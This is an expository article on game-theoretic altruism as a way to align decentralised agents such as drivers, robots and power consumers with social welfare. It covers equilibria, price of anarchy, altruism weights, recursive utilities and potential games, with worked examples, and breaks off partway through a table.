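# Altruism as a way to align decentralised agents with social welfare

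## Selfish agents, social welfare and the gap between them

In game theory, an altruistic agent gives some weight to others' payoffs as well as its own. Economists, computer scientists and engineers have studied altruism as a way to improve decentralised systems, in which many agents make their own choices. Drivers on a road network are the usual example. Others are firms in a supply chain, households that buy and sell power on a grid, and servers in a data centre. When each agent considers only its own payoff, the group often does worse than it could. The proposal is to improve the result by changing the agents' preferences while leaving the choices to them.

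Whether altruism can align decentralised agents with social welfare depends on how social welfare is defined and how far selfish choices fall short of it. Game theory has fairly exact terms for both.

### Games, equilibria and the Prisoner's Dilemma

A game consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff function for each agent, which assigns a number to every combination of actions the agents might choose. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, John Nash (1951) worked out the theory for agents that act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions. The number that agent i receives is its material payoff, u_i, which represents what the agent gets for itself (money, time saved, energy) before counting any concern for others.

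A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no agent can gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one, if agents may randomise among their actions. The definition requires only stability, so an equilibrium can be bad for every agent.

The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In the story behind the name, they are prisoners who can stay silent or confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* labels the four possible payoffs T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for joint cooperation, P (punishment) for joint defection, and S ("sucker") for cooperating alone. The table uses T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, and gives the first agent's payoff and then the second's.

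| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| First agent defects | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 6 and cooperating yields 4. If the other defects, defecting yields 2 and cooperating yields 1. Defection is a dominant action because it is better whatever the other agent does, so both agents defect. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives them a total of 4, whereas mutual cooperation would give them 8.

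In this reasoning, each agent ignores its effect on the other, which economists call an externality. When an agent switches from cooperating to defecting against a cooperator, it gains 2 and the other loses 3. Against a defector, it gains 1 and the other loses 4. Each switch benefits the agent that makes it but reduces the total payoff, first from 8 to 7 and then from 7 to 4.

### Measuring the good of the group

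Pareto optimality compares outcomes without adding up the agents' payoffs. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make some agent better off without making another worse off. Joint defection is not Pareto optimal, because both agents prefer joint cooperation. The other three outcomes are, including the two in which one agent gets 6 and the other gets 1, because moving from either of those to joint cooperation would lower the defector's payoff by 2. Pareto optimality therefore rules out the worst outcome here but does not rank the other three.

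A social welfare function, W, ranks outcomes by combining all the agents' payoffs into a single number to maximise. The most common one is the sum, W = u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses this sum to define a strict social dilemma as a game in which every act of defection lowers total welfare, every agent still does better by defecting, and all agents prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. The payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 1 meet all three conditions.

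Adding the agents' payoffs together requires an assumption that the argument for defection did not need. Showing that defection is dominant requires knowing only which payoffs are larger, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the numbers only as a ranking. Ranking a total of 8 above a total of 7 assumes that one unit of payoff means the same for both agents. Nash, writing about cooperative games, thought it needlessly restrictive to assume even that different agents' payoffs are comparable. Altruism needs some such assumption, because an agent that gives weight to another's payoff needs an exchange rate between that payoff and its own.

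### Two roads

Much of the research on selfishness and altruism uses congestion games, which can have many agents and many equilibria, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has two agents and one equilibrium. In a congestion game, each agent chooses one or more resources, such as the roads that make up a route. If x_e agents use resource e, each of them bears a cost ℓ_e(x_e) that depends on how many of them there are. An agent's own cost is the sum of these costs over the resources it has chosen, and the group's total cost is the sum of x_e · ℓ_e(x_e) over all resources. An agent's material payoff is the negative of its cost, so lower costs are better.

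Suppose four drivers each take one of two roads from the same start to the same destination. The narrow road takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it. The wide road always takes 4 minutes.

| Drivers on the narrow road | Minutes on the narrow road | Total minutes, all drivers | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 9 + 4 = 13 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 4 + 8 = 12 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 12 = 13 | no |
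| 0 | – | 16 | no |

The best outcome splits the drivers evenly, for a total travel time of 12 minutes. But a driver on the wide road spends 4 minutes there and would spend only 3 after joining the two on the narrow road, so one of them switches. Three drivers on the narrow road is an equilibrium, because the driver left on the wide road would still take 4 minutes after switching. All four on the narrow road is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by moving to a road that takes just as long.

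When a game has more than one equilibrium, the loss from selfishness can depend on which one the agents reach. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, here 16/12, or 4/3. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium, here 13/12. In games with payoffs, the highest possible total is divided by the equilibrium total instead, so 1 still means no loss and larger values mean more loss. Both prices are 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, because its only equilibrium gives a total of 4 out of a possible 8.

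*The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, gives a practical reason for the second ratio's name. Agents in a network usually interact through a protocol, which in effect proposes a solution that each agent can accept or abandon. The protocol's designer will want the best solution that no agent abandons, which is the best equilibrium. The price of anarchy suits situations where nothing mediates between the agents.

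The price of stability and the price of anarchy can differ greatly. In one of Anshelevich and colleagues' examples, k agents need to connect the same two points and can use either of two links, one costing 1 in total and the other costing k. The users of a link split its cost equally. If all of them use the cheap link, each pays 1/k, which is stable and the best possible outcome. If all of them use the expensive link, each pays 1, and an agent that moved to the cheap link alone would also pay 1, so nobody has a reason to move. The price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is k.

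The four-driver game is atomic, which means that each driver's choice changes the traffic. A nonatomic game has a continuum of agents, each too small to affect the outcome alone. Roughgarden (2016), in *Over-Provisioning and Atomic Selfish Routing*, recommends the atomic model when individual users control a non-negligible share of the traffic. For a city's commuters, the nonatomic model is usually a good enough approximation.

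The nonatomic two-road example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of drivers use it, and the wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and, with x = 1, spends an hour travelling. The average time for any split is x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1 hours. This is lowest at x = ½, where it equals ¾ of an hour, so the ratio of the selfish average to the best possible average is again 4/3.

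An additional driver on the narrow road spends x hours there and also imposes an externality, delaying the drivers already on it by a total of another x hours. The trip therefore adds 2x hours to the group's total travel time. A driver compares x with 1 and always takes the narrow road, whereas the group benefits from adding drivers there only until 2x reaches 1, at x = ½. That split would leave nobody worse off, since half the drivers would still take an hour and the other half would take thirty minutes. However, each driver on the wide road would want to switch back to the narrow one.

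*Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) covers both nonatomic and atomic routing games. In nonatomic games whose travel times never fall as traffic grows, all equilibria have the same total travel time, so the price of anarchy equals the price of stability. When travel time on each road is a constant plus a multiple of the traffic, the highest price of anarchy on any network is 4/3. In atomic games, equilibria can differ in total travel time. With n drivers, n even, and a wide road that takes n minutes, the two kinds of equilibrium have totals of n² and n² − n + 1, against a best possible total of ¾n². The better equilibrium's advantage shrinks as n grows, with its ratio to the best possible total rising from 13/12 with four drivers to about 1.32 with a hundred. On other networks with the same form of travel time, the atomic price of anarchy can reach 5/2.

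Both prices assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, consider this assumption very suspect for agents with limited computing power, because equilibria can be hard to find.

### Where the gap comes from

Altruism might close the gap by changing what each agent cares about, while each still acts alone. An altruistic agent maximises an altruistic utility, v_i, which is its own material payoff plus some weighted amount of the others' payoffs. The new preferences change which outcomes are equilibria, but not the standard for judging outcomes. Chen and colleagues compute both prices from the original costs, reasoning that a traffic jam delays drivers just as much however they feel about it.

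Whether altruism can close the gap depends on what causes it, because altruism directly changes only one possible cause, the agents' aims. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, those aims are the only cause. Telling the two agents about the better outcome, or letting them talk, would not change the payoffs, so each would still do better by defecting.

Agents can also fail to coordinate. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, attribute inefficiency both to self-interest and to local decision-making, in which each agent ignores what it could do jointly with the others. They add that far fewer studies have looked closely at local decision-making than at agents' objectives. A game from Nash's paper isolates the problem. Two agents each pick one of two actions; both receive 1 if both pick the first, and both receive 0 otherwise. If both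 pick the second, neither can gain by switching alone, so they are in an equilibrium where both receive 0. Because their interests are identical, putting weight on the other's payoff would make no difference. Nash rightly calls this equilibrium unstable, because any chance that the other agent will pick the first action is reason enough to switch. But if both agents receive ½ for jointly picking the second action, the bad equilibrium becomes quite stable, since an agent that switched alone would lose ½.

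The price of stability helps to tell the two causes apart. If it is above 1, even the best equilibrium is worse than the optimum, and selfish agents will not stay at the optimum even if advised to. If it is 1 and the price of anarchy is higher, an optimal outcome is stable but the agents may fail to reach it. The four drivers face both problems to some extent.

The welfare function may also be the wrong one. If a group should be judged by its worst-off member, a principle that Willis and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls, then agents with perfectly tuned concern for the sum would be serving the wrong goal. For the four drivers, the longest trip is 4 minutes in every row of the table, so all the outcomes are equally good by this standard and there is no gap to close. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation remains best, with a minimum payoff of 4. But once one agent has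 defected, a second defection counts as an improvement because it raises the minimum from 1 to 2, so Willis and colleagues do not class the game as a social dilemma under this measure.

There are also alternatives to altruism. Payments, such as a toll on the narrow road, change the material payoffs but leave the agents just as selfish. Binding agreements let agents commit jointly before they act, through contracts or through coalitions, which an umpire enforces in Nash's account. Under central control, an authority picks every agent's action. Ferguson and colleagues note that this may be impractical when the system is very large, its operator cannot direct every agent, or the best combination of actions is too hard to compute.

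## What it means to give weight to other agents' payoffs

The most common formula for altruistic utility mixes an agent's own payoff with the welfare of the whole group:

v_i = (1 − α)u_i + αW

Chen and colleagues use this formula and trace the idea to the economist John Ledyard's 1995 survey of public goods experiments. In these experiments, people decide how much of their own money to put into a pot that benefits everyone.

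When W is the sum of all payoffs, it already contains u_i. The agent's own payoff therefore appears twice, with weights 1 − α and α, which add up to 1:

v_i = (1 − α)u_i + α(u_i + others' payoffs) = u_i + α · (others' payoffs)

The altruism weight α is how much an agent values a unit of others' payoff relative to a unit of its own. An agent with α = ¼ will give up one unit of its own payoff if the others gain more than four in total. An agent is selfish at α = 0, while at α = 1 every agent's utility equals W, so they all have the same aim.

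This simplification holds only for sums. If W is the payoff of the worst-off agent i, that agent's altruistic utility is u_i for any α, and the only payoff besides its own that any other agent gives weight to is u_i.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 1, α = ½ produces these altruistic utilities for the agent choosing the row:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
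| Agent cooperates | 4 + ½ · 4 = 6 | 1 + ½ · 6 = 4 |
| Agent defects | 6 + ½ · 1 = 6.5 | 2 + ½ · 2 = 3 |

Cooperating is now the better reply to a defector, so joint defection is no longer an equilibrium. Defecting is still slightly better against a cooperator. If neither agent randomises, exactly one cooperates in equilibrium. The total material payoff is then 7, compared with 4 for selfish agents and a maximum of 8.

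### Converting between versions of the model

Papers define the weight differently. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, compare four versions. In their own, an agent's utility is its full payoff plus a times total welfare. Caragiannis and co-authors split a weight of 1 between the agent's payoff and everyone else's, giving the others a share ξ. Chen and Kempe use the average payoff of the n agents instead of the total, with weight β. All of these describe the same preferences once the weights are converted to match, because multiplying an agent's utility by a positive constant does not change which action it prefers.

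| Altruistic utility | Weight in terms of α | At α = ½, two agents | At full altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − α)u_i + αW | α | ½ | 1 |
| u_i + aW | a = α/(1 − α) | 1 | no finite value |
| (1 − ξ)u_i + ξ(W − u_i) | ξ = α/(1 + α) | ⅓ | ½ |
| (1 − β)u_i + (β/n)W | β = nα/(1 + (n − 1)α) | ⅔ | 1 |

The weights are easy to misread. A value of ξ = ½ means full altruism, though it looks partial. Any higher value means caring more about each other agent than about oneself, which Chen and colleagues' model excludes. The meaning of β depends on group size, so β = ½ corresponds to α = ⅓ in a pair but to an α of about 0.01 among a hundred agents. No finite value of a reaches full altruism, because the agent's own payoff always keeps some extra weight.

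### Unequal weights and Hamilton's rule

A single α treats all pairs of agents alike. The more general version gives each pair its own weight:

v_i = u_i + Σ γ_ij u_j, summing over all agents j other than i

The weights γ_ij form a matrix in which row i shows how much agent i cares about each of the others. The matrix need not be symmetric, since one agent can care about another who does not care in return. If every agent has its own general level of altruism, all the entries in a row are equal. If agents form coalitions that care only about their own members, γ_ij is 1 within a coalition and 0 outside it. Chen and colleagues describe collusion in traffic networks as this kind of local altruism. A negative weight represents spite, and they caution that several results for altruists do not carry over directly to spiteful agents.

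Biologists have used a weight of this kind since the 1960s. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, gives a condition under which genes for altruism are likely to spread:

r_ij · B_j ≥ C_i

Here C_i is the cost of an act to organism i, B_j is the benefit to organism j, and r_ij is their genetic relatedness. The act changes u_i + r_ij u_j by r_ij B_j − C_i, so an agent with γ_ij = r_ij gains altruistic utility exactly when r_ij B_j > C_i.

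*Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) illustrates the rule with a lioness that could feed her sister's starving cub. Feeding it saves one offspring for the sister, but the lioness's own healthy cub gets less food, a loss equivalent to a quarter of an offspring. With relatedness set at ½, the weighted benefit of ½ exceeds the loss of ¼, so she should feed her sister's cub.

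For engineered agents, Butler and Egerstedt replace reproductive success with progress on a task, and relatedness with relative importance, r_ij = w_j/w_i, where w_i is the importance of agent i's task. Unlike genetic relatedness, this ratio can exceed 1. If the red agent's task matters twice as much as the blue agent's, blue gives red's progress a weight of 2 and red gives blue's a weight of ½. (Similar value-based weights can point a whole team of robots at one weighted total.)

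Butler and Egerstedt simulate two agents that must swap positions on a plane. Each agent makes the most progress by heading straight for its goal, but agents that come within a set distance repel each other. If both go straight, the repulsion cancels their motion and they get stuck. The researchers then allow an agent only movements that help the other at least as much as they set it back. When the agents are equally important, they get past each other. When one agent is less important, it backs away from its goal until there is room to pass, and takes the longer detour.

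The simulation shows that a Hamilton-type condition can break a deadlock, but its trade-off between cost and benefit is only roughly calibrated. Butler and Egerstedt point out that their cost measures an agent's speed towards its goal while their benefit measures a change in speed, so the units do not match. They address this in a more general version of the method.

Passing Hamilton's test is also different from maximising altruistic utility. Suppose an agent can go straight on, which gives it 3 units of progress and has an effect of −4 on the other agent. A small detour gives it 2 units and has an effect of −1, while a large detour gives it 1 unit and has an effect of 2. With a weight of 1 on the other agent's payoff, going straight fails the test (3 − 4 is negative) and both detours pass. An agent that maximises its own progress subject to the test takes the small detour, for a total of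 1. An agent that maximises altruistic utility takes the large detour, for a total of 3. The lioness has only two options, so the distinction does not arise for her.

### Caring about others' payoffs or about their utilities

In all these formulas, agents care about each other's material payoffs. They might instead care about each other's utilities, which include the others' concern for third parties. If Ann gives weight ½ to Ben's utility, and Ben gives weight ½ to Cara's, then Ann's utility includes ¼ of Cara's payoff even if Ann doesn't care about Cara directly.

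When concern runs in both directions, each utility depends on the other, and one has to solve for all of them together. Let s_ij be the weight that agent i gives to agent j's utility, and let A be the matrix of these weights, with zeros on the diagonal. Then

v = u + Av, and so v = (I − A)⁻¹u

where u and v list all the agents' payoffs and utilities, and I is the identity matrix. The solution expresses each utility in terms of material payoffs alone, so it amounts to a matrix of weights γ_ij once each agent's own payoff has been scaled to have weight 1.

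Suppose that n agents all give each other's utilities the same weight s. Write V for the sum of the utilities and U for the sum of the material payoffs. Each agent has v_i = u_i + s(V − v_i), and adding these equations over all agents gives V = U + (n − 1)sV, or

V = U/(1 − (n − 1)s)

Substituting this back into the equation for v_i and dividing by the coefficient on u_i gives the effective weight on each other agent's material payoff:

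α = s/(1 − (n − 2)s), valid while (n − 1)s is below 1

For two agents, the effective weight is s. For four agents with s = 0.2, it is 0.2/(1 − 0.4) = ⅓. If the four agents care only about each other's material payoffs, the weight is 0.2. If they care about each other's utilities, which include this concern for others, it rises to 0.25. Adding another layer of concern raises it to about 0.29, and the weight converges to ⅓ as more layers are added.

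The condition on (n − 1)s keeps the sum of these echoes finite. An extra unit of payoff for one agent raises the other three agents' utilities by 0.2 each, or 0.6 in total. Those gains raise total utility by another 0.36, and so on. Each round is 0.6 times the one before, so total utility rises by 2.5 units. At s = ⅓, each round is as large as the last, so the sum grows without limit. As s approaches this boundary, the effective weight approaches 1, so recursive altruists can get arbitrarily close to full altruism, but their utilities grow without limit. At the boundary, the equations have no solution unless the material payoffs sum to zero.

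Past the boundary, the algebra gives an answer again, but the answer makes no sense. With four agents and s = 0.4, the formula gives an effective weight of 2, but the coefficients on every agent's payoff, including one's own, are negative, so agents who care a great deal about each other would all prefer everyone to be poorer.

The boundary also depends on the size of the group. A weight of 0.2 on utilities is equivalent to α = ½ with five agents and has no solution with six. It therefore matters whether "a weight of 0.2" refers to payoffs or to utilities.

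Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, showed when interdependent utilities determine a unique set of ordinary preferences. His central tool is the dominant-diagonal matrix. Roughly, a system has this property if the agents' utilities can be rescaled so that the others' combined influence on any one agent is less than 1. With equal weights, this condition is (n − 1)s < 1. Bergstrom also extended the theory to an infinite sequence of people, such as generations that care about their descendants. Jamison, in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, applied the model to games, arguing that players' final preferences are often unknown at the outset and that it helps to build them up from the players' concern for one another.

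Most work on altruism in congestion games avoids recursive definitions. Chen and colleagues define altruism using only material costs, and note that recursive definitions reduce to theirs under certain technical conditions.

### When agents affect each other only through their utilities

Recursive preferences lead to a surprisingly strong result about equilibria. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, study situations in which an agent's utility depends on its own action, x_i, and on the other agents' utilities, but not directly on their actions:

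v_i = f_i(x_i, others' utilities)

They prove that every equilibrium of such a game is Pareto optimal, whether the agents love each other, hate each other, or do some of both.

The theorem needs three conditions. The first, coherence, requires that every combination of actions leads to exactly one set of utilities and that very large utilities shrink when fed back through the functions f_i. Two people whose utilities are each 1 plus the other's fail this condition, because no pair of numbers satisfies both equations. Two people whose utilities are each the square root of the other's also fail it, because both utilities could be 0 or both could be 1. The second condition is that coherence also holds within any subset of agents, with the other agents' utilities fixed. The third is that each f_i varies continuously with the others' utilities.

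The result is easiest to explain in the linear case, where agent i's utility v_i is f_i(x_i) plus a weighted sum of the others' utilities. Solving these equations for the utilities shows that agent i's action x_i affects everyone's utility only through f_i(x_i), which has a positive coefficient in agent i's own utility. Each agent therefore maximises f_i(x_i) whatever the others do. If all the weights are positive, this is also the best choice for everyone else.

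Hatred makes the result less obvious, since two enemies might both gain if both had less. Ray and Vohra give Bergstrom's example, in which Hatfield and McCoy can each drink up to one unit of whiskey, and each man's utility v_i is the amount he drinks, x_i, minus twice the other's utility. Solving the two equations gives v_i = −⅓x_i + ⅔x_j. The signs have flipped, as they did for the four over-affectionate agents, so drinking lowers a man's own utility and raises his enemy's. Both abstain and get 0, although both would get ⅓ if they drank. The theorem does not cover this case, because hatred this strong violates coherence. If each man instead subtracts half the other's utility, both drink, and no joint change in their drinking makes one better off without hurting the other.

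None of this makes ordinary games efficient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the act of defecting harms the cooperator, rather than the defector's happiness about it. Drivers also delay one another through their actions. Giving these agents altruistic utilities does not remove the direct effects of what they do.

One can rewrite the Prisoner's Dilemma in Ray and Vohra's format, but the conditions then fail. With the payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 1 again, the function for a cooperating agent must return 4 when the other agent's utility is 4, to match joint cooperation. It must return at most 2 when the other's utility is 2, so that joint defection is an equilibrium. Coherence requires the function to return more than its input when the input is very negative. If the function is also continuous, it must equal its input at some number no greater than 2. Joint cooperation would then be compatible with both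 agents having utility 4 and with both having that lower number, which violates uniqueness. Ray and Vohra show that continuity and coherence cannot both hold in any such rewriting of a game with an inefficient equilibrium, and they state that they do not take equilibria to be efficient in general.

Even where the theorem applies, a Pareto optimal outcome can have much lower total welfare than the maximum. Suppose that three agents each choose a number x_i between 0 and 1. The third agent's utility is x_3, and each of the other two has utility x_i minus 0.9 times the third agent's utility. In equilibrium all three choose 1, and their utilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 1, a total of 1.2. If the third agent chose 0 instead, the utilities would be 1, 1 and 0, which gives the maximum total of 2. The equilibrium is still Pareto optimal, because any other choice by the third agent would make that agent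 worse off.

The gap disappears when all the feelings are positive. Ray and Vohra show that one set of utilities is then at least as good for every agent as any other, and that every equilibrium produces it. In the linear case, however, altruism doesn't change the outcome, because selfish agents would have chosen the same actions.

Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, extend the theorem to stronger feelings. Their condition, non-explosive mutual affection, requires that after any outside change in utilities, at least one agent's response does not reinforce the change in its own utility. For two agents in the linear case, the product of their weights on each other's utility must be below 1. One agent may then care about the other more than about itself, which Ray and Vohra's conditions exclude. However, the extension requires smooth utility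 functions, while Ray and Vohra need only continuity. It also allows weights of 3 and −3, even though two such agents would move further and further from consistent utilities if they repeatedly updated their own in response to each other's.

For linear systems in which the f_i are concave (each further increase in an action brings no more than the last), Heifetz and colleagues show that an equilibrium maximises some weighted sum of utilities with positive welfare weights. But those weights depend on the agents' feelings. In the three-agent example, if the other two agents have equal weights, the disliked agent's weight must be at least 1.8 times theirs, so the equilibrium does not maximise the unweighted sum.

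Heifetz and colleagues show that the result can fail when agents share a resource, using a couple from Bergstrom's earlier paper *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*. Romeo and Juliet start with one portion of spaghetti each and can trade it for money. In Heifetz and colleagues' version, Romeo gives Juliet's utility a weight of 2, and Juliet gives his a weight of ¼. The product of the weights is ½, so their affection is not explosive. In the market equilibrium each eats one portion, which yields utilities of 6 for Romeo and 2.5 for Juliet, leaving money aside. If Romeo ate about 0.3 portions and Juliet 1.7, both would be better off, at about 6.3 and 2.9. But each can choose only their own consumption, and buying less does not give that food to the other. Because the supply is fixed, what one can eat depends on what the other eats, so they no longer affect each other only through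 their utilities.

### Reciprocity, fairness and the pleasure of giving

Altruism in this sense is one of several social preferences that can lead to the same generous act for different reasons. A reciprocal agent helps those who have helped it, or who it believes mean well, and withholds help from those who have not. An inequity-averse agent dislikes gaps between its own payoff and others'. Some people enjoy giving itself, which the economist James Andreoni called "warm-glow" giving in 1990.

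Suppose that agent A has 5 units and agent B has 10. A can give up 1 unit to give B 3 units, and B has previously refused to do the same for A. The table shows what A does in this case and in three variations that each change one detail. The altruist has α = ½, the inequity-averse agent loses half a unit of utility for every unit of difference between what A and B have, and the warm-glow giver gets 2 units of pleasure from giving.

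| A's motive | Original case | B had helped A | B gains only 1 | B starts with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | pays | pays | refuses | pays |
| Reciprocity | refuses | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Inequity aversion | refuses | refuses | refuses | pays |
| Pleasure of giving | pays | pays | pays | pays |

The altruist pays in the original case because half of B's gain is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1. B's wealth and past behaviour don't affect this decision. The warm-glow giver also pays, but would do so even if the gift were nearly useless to B, so this motive is a poor guide to social welfare.

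Inequity aversion behaves like an altruism weight that depends on who is ahead. With the numbers used here, A is fully altruistic towards a poorer B (γ = 1) and mildly spiteful towards a richer one (γ = −⅓). Inequity aversion can therefore lead an agent to reject an act that raises the total payoff, as in the original case. But researchers have also built it into learning agents to encourage cooperation.

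Under reciprocity, the weight on B's payoff depends on B's conduct or intentions. Economists such as Matthew Rabin and David Levine have modelled this with players who form beliefs about one another. Chen and colleagues consider such models well suited to experiments, but less suited to calculating how far equilibria fall short of the optimum. A fixed altruism weight can be applied using only the payoffs, but an agent with one will keep helping B no matter how often B refuses to help in return.

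## When altruistic weights make agents jointly maximise welfare

Each agent controls only its own action, so a group of altruists will maximise social welfare only if the switches that appeal to each agent are also good for the group. For a welfare function that adds up payoffs, altruism weights can produce this match exactly. The general form is

W = λ_1u_1 + λ_2u_2 + … + λ_nu_n

where every welfare weight λ_i is positive. The plain sum is the case in which they all equal 1. The proof relies on potential games, in which a single function captures every agent's incentives.

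### Potential games

Suppose agent i switches to a different action while the others keep theirs, and let Δ stand for the resulting change in any quantity. A game is an exact potential game if some function P of the agents' combined choices satisfies

Δu_i = ΔP

for every agent and every possible switch. It is a weighted potential game if each agent has a fixed positive number w_i such that w_iΔu_i = ΔP. In both cases, the potential P rises exactly when the agent that switches gains.

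Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game has an exact potential, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in 1996. Rosenthal's potential is the sum of the travel times that drivers would face on arrival if they joined each road one at a time. With three of the four drivers on the narrow road and one on the wide road, this gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 minutes, compared with an actual total of 13. Any driver can count as the last to arrive, so a driver who changes roads removes the last term for the old road and adds a new last term for the other. The sum therefore changes by exactly as much as that driver's own travel time. Because an improvement lowers travel time and so lowers the sum, P is the negative of the sum.

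If there are finitely many combinations of actions and agents improve their utility one at a time, they must eventually stop. Each improvement raises P, so the agents can never return to an earlier combination, and they eventually run out of new ones. They can stop only where no agent gains by switching, which is a Nash equilibrium. The agents can move in any order and need not find their best action each time, but they do have to take turns. With two drivers on each road, both drivers on the wide road might switch at once, each expecting a 3-minute trip on the narrow road, and the trip would then take 4 minutes.

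Matching pennies is a game without a potential. Two agents each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 to the second if they differ. Whoever is losing can always win by turning their coin over, so the agents keep switching forever.

### Weights that turn welfare into a potential

Suppose that agent i gives agent j's payoff the weight γ_ij = λ_j/λ_i, the ratio of their welfare weights. If agent i switches actions, its altruistic utility changes by

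Δv_i = Δu_i + Σ (λ_j/λ_i)Δu_j, summing over all agents j other than i

Multiplying both sides by λ_i gives

λ_iΔv_i = λ_iΔu_i + Σ λ_jΔu_j = ΔW

Welfare is therefore a weighted potential of the altruistic game, with w_i = λ_i. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (Butler, Certório and colleagues, 2026) proves this for teams of robots, but the argument works for any game because it requires no assumptions about how payoffs depend on actions.

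The result is simple because, with these weights, v_i equals W/λ_i, so all the agents have the same goal and only measure it in different units. Applying it in practice requires each agent to know how its actions affect everyone it cares about.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal welfare weights, the first agent's payoff might count double, so that W = 2u_1 + u_2. The first agent then gives the second's payoff a weight of ½, and the second gives the first's a weight of 2.

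| Outcome | u_1, u_2 | W | v_1 | v_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4, 4 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Only the second cooperates | 6, 1 | 13 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1, 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gains ½ by defecting. Multiplying this gain by λ_1 = 2 gives 1, which is the rise in W from 12 to 13. The second agent prefers to cooperate whatever the first one does. In the only equilibrium, the first agent therefore defects and the second cooperates, which maximises W. Whether that outcome is desirable depends on how the welfare weights were chosen.

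With these weights, a welfare maximum is always an equilibrium, because no switch can raise W above its maximum and so none can raise any agent's altruistic utility. The price of stability in terms of W is therefore 1.

### Why other weights fail in some games

The weights λ_j/λ_i are also the only ones that work in every game. Consider a game in which only agent i has a choice. It can do nothing or give up c of its own payoff to raise agent j's by 1. Helping raises W if c is less than λ_j/λ_i, while agent i helps if c is less than γ_ij. If these thresholds differ, agent i makes the wrong choice for any c between them. For example, if welfare is the plain sum of payoffs, an agent with γ_ij = ½ refuses to give up 0.7 to give the other 1, and an agent with γ_ij = 2 gives up 1.5 to do so.

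It follows that the weights in each pair must be reciprocals:

γ_ij · γ_ji = (λ_j/λ_i) · (λ_i/λ_j) = 1

If one agent weights another's payoff at twice its own, the other must weight the first agent's payoff at half its own. With three or more agents, the weights must also satisfy γ_ik = γ_ij · γ_jk. If Ann counts a unit of Ben's payoff as two of her own, and Ben counts a unit of Cara's as two of his, then Ann must count a unit of Cara's as four of her own.

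If no agent may value another's payoff above its own, every weight is at most 1, and two such weights can have a product of 1 only if both are 1. The welfare weights must then also be equal. Under this restriction, the only exact solution is therefore full altruism, with the plain sum of payoffs as the welfare function. Two partial altruists with α = 0.9 have a product of 0.81, so they will fail to maximise welfare in at least one game.

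Partial altruism can still be enough in particular games. With α = ¾, for instance, cooperation is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 1.

Agents with other weights can also have a potential in special classes of games, but it may not be the intended welfare function. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) proves that an exact potential exists when costs rise linearly with traffic, even if drivers differ in how altruistic they are. Another class appears in work by Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*. Each agent there puts a weight a_i on a collective benefit and also has an individual reward or cost that depends only on its own action. Electricity consumers with a common carbon target are one example. If B is the collective benefit and c_i is agent i's private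 cost, its utility is a_iB − c_i. Dividing by a_i shows that the agents share the potential

B − c_1/a_1 − c_2/a_2 − … − c_n/a_n

The private cost of an agent with a_i = ¼ counts four times as heavily as that of an agent with a_i = 1. The households jointly maximise an objective, but it gives the most weight to the private costs of the least altruistic ones.

### The potential under partial altruism

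Partial altruists with the same α have a potential whenever selfish agents would have one. If the selfish game has an exact potential P, then v_i = (1 − α)u_i + αW changes by

Δv_i = (1 − α)Δu_i + αΔW = (1 − α)ΔP + αΔW

so (1 − α)P + αW is an exact potential for the altruistic game. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, use this formula to show that equally altruistic drivers always have an equilibrium and reach one by improving in turn. Equal altruism matters here, because a mix of altruists and egoists can have no equilibrium without randomising.

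The table applies the formula to the four drivers. It gives potentials as costs, in minutes, so drivers move towards lower numbers. The column for α = 0 is Rosenthal's potential, and the column for α = 1 is the total travel time.

| Drivers on the narrow road | α = 0 | α = ¼ | α = ¾ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 10.75 | 12.25 | 13 |
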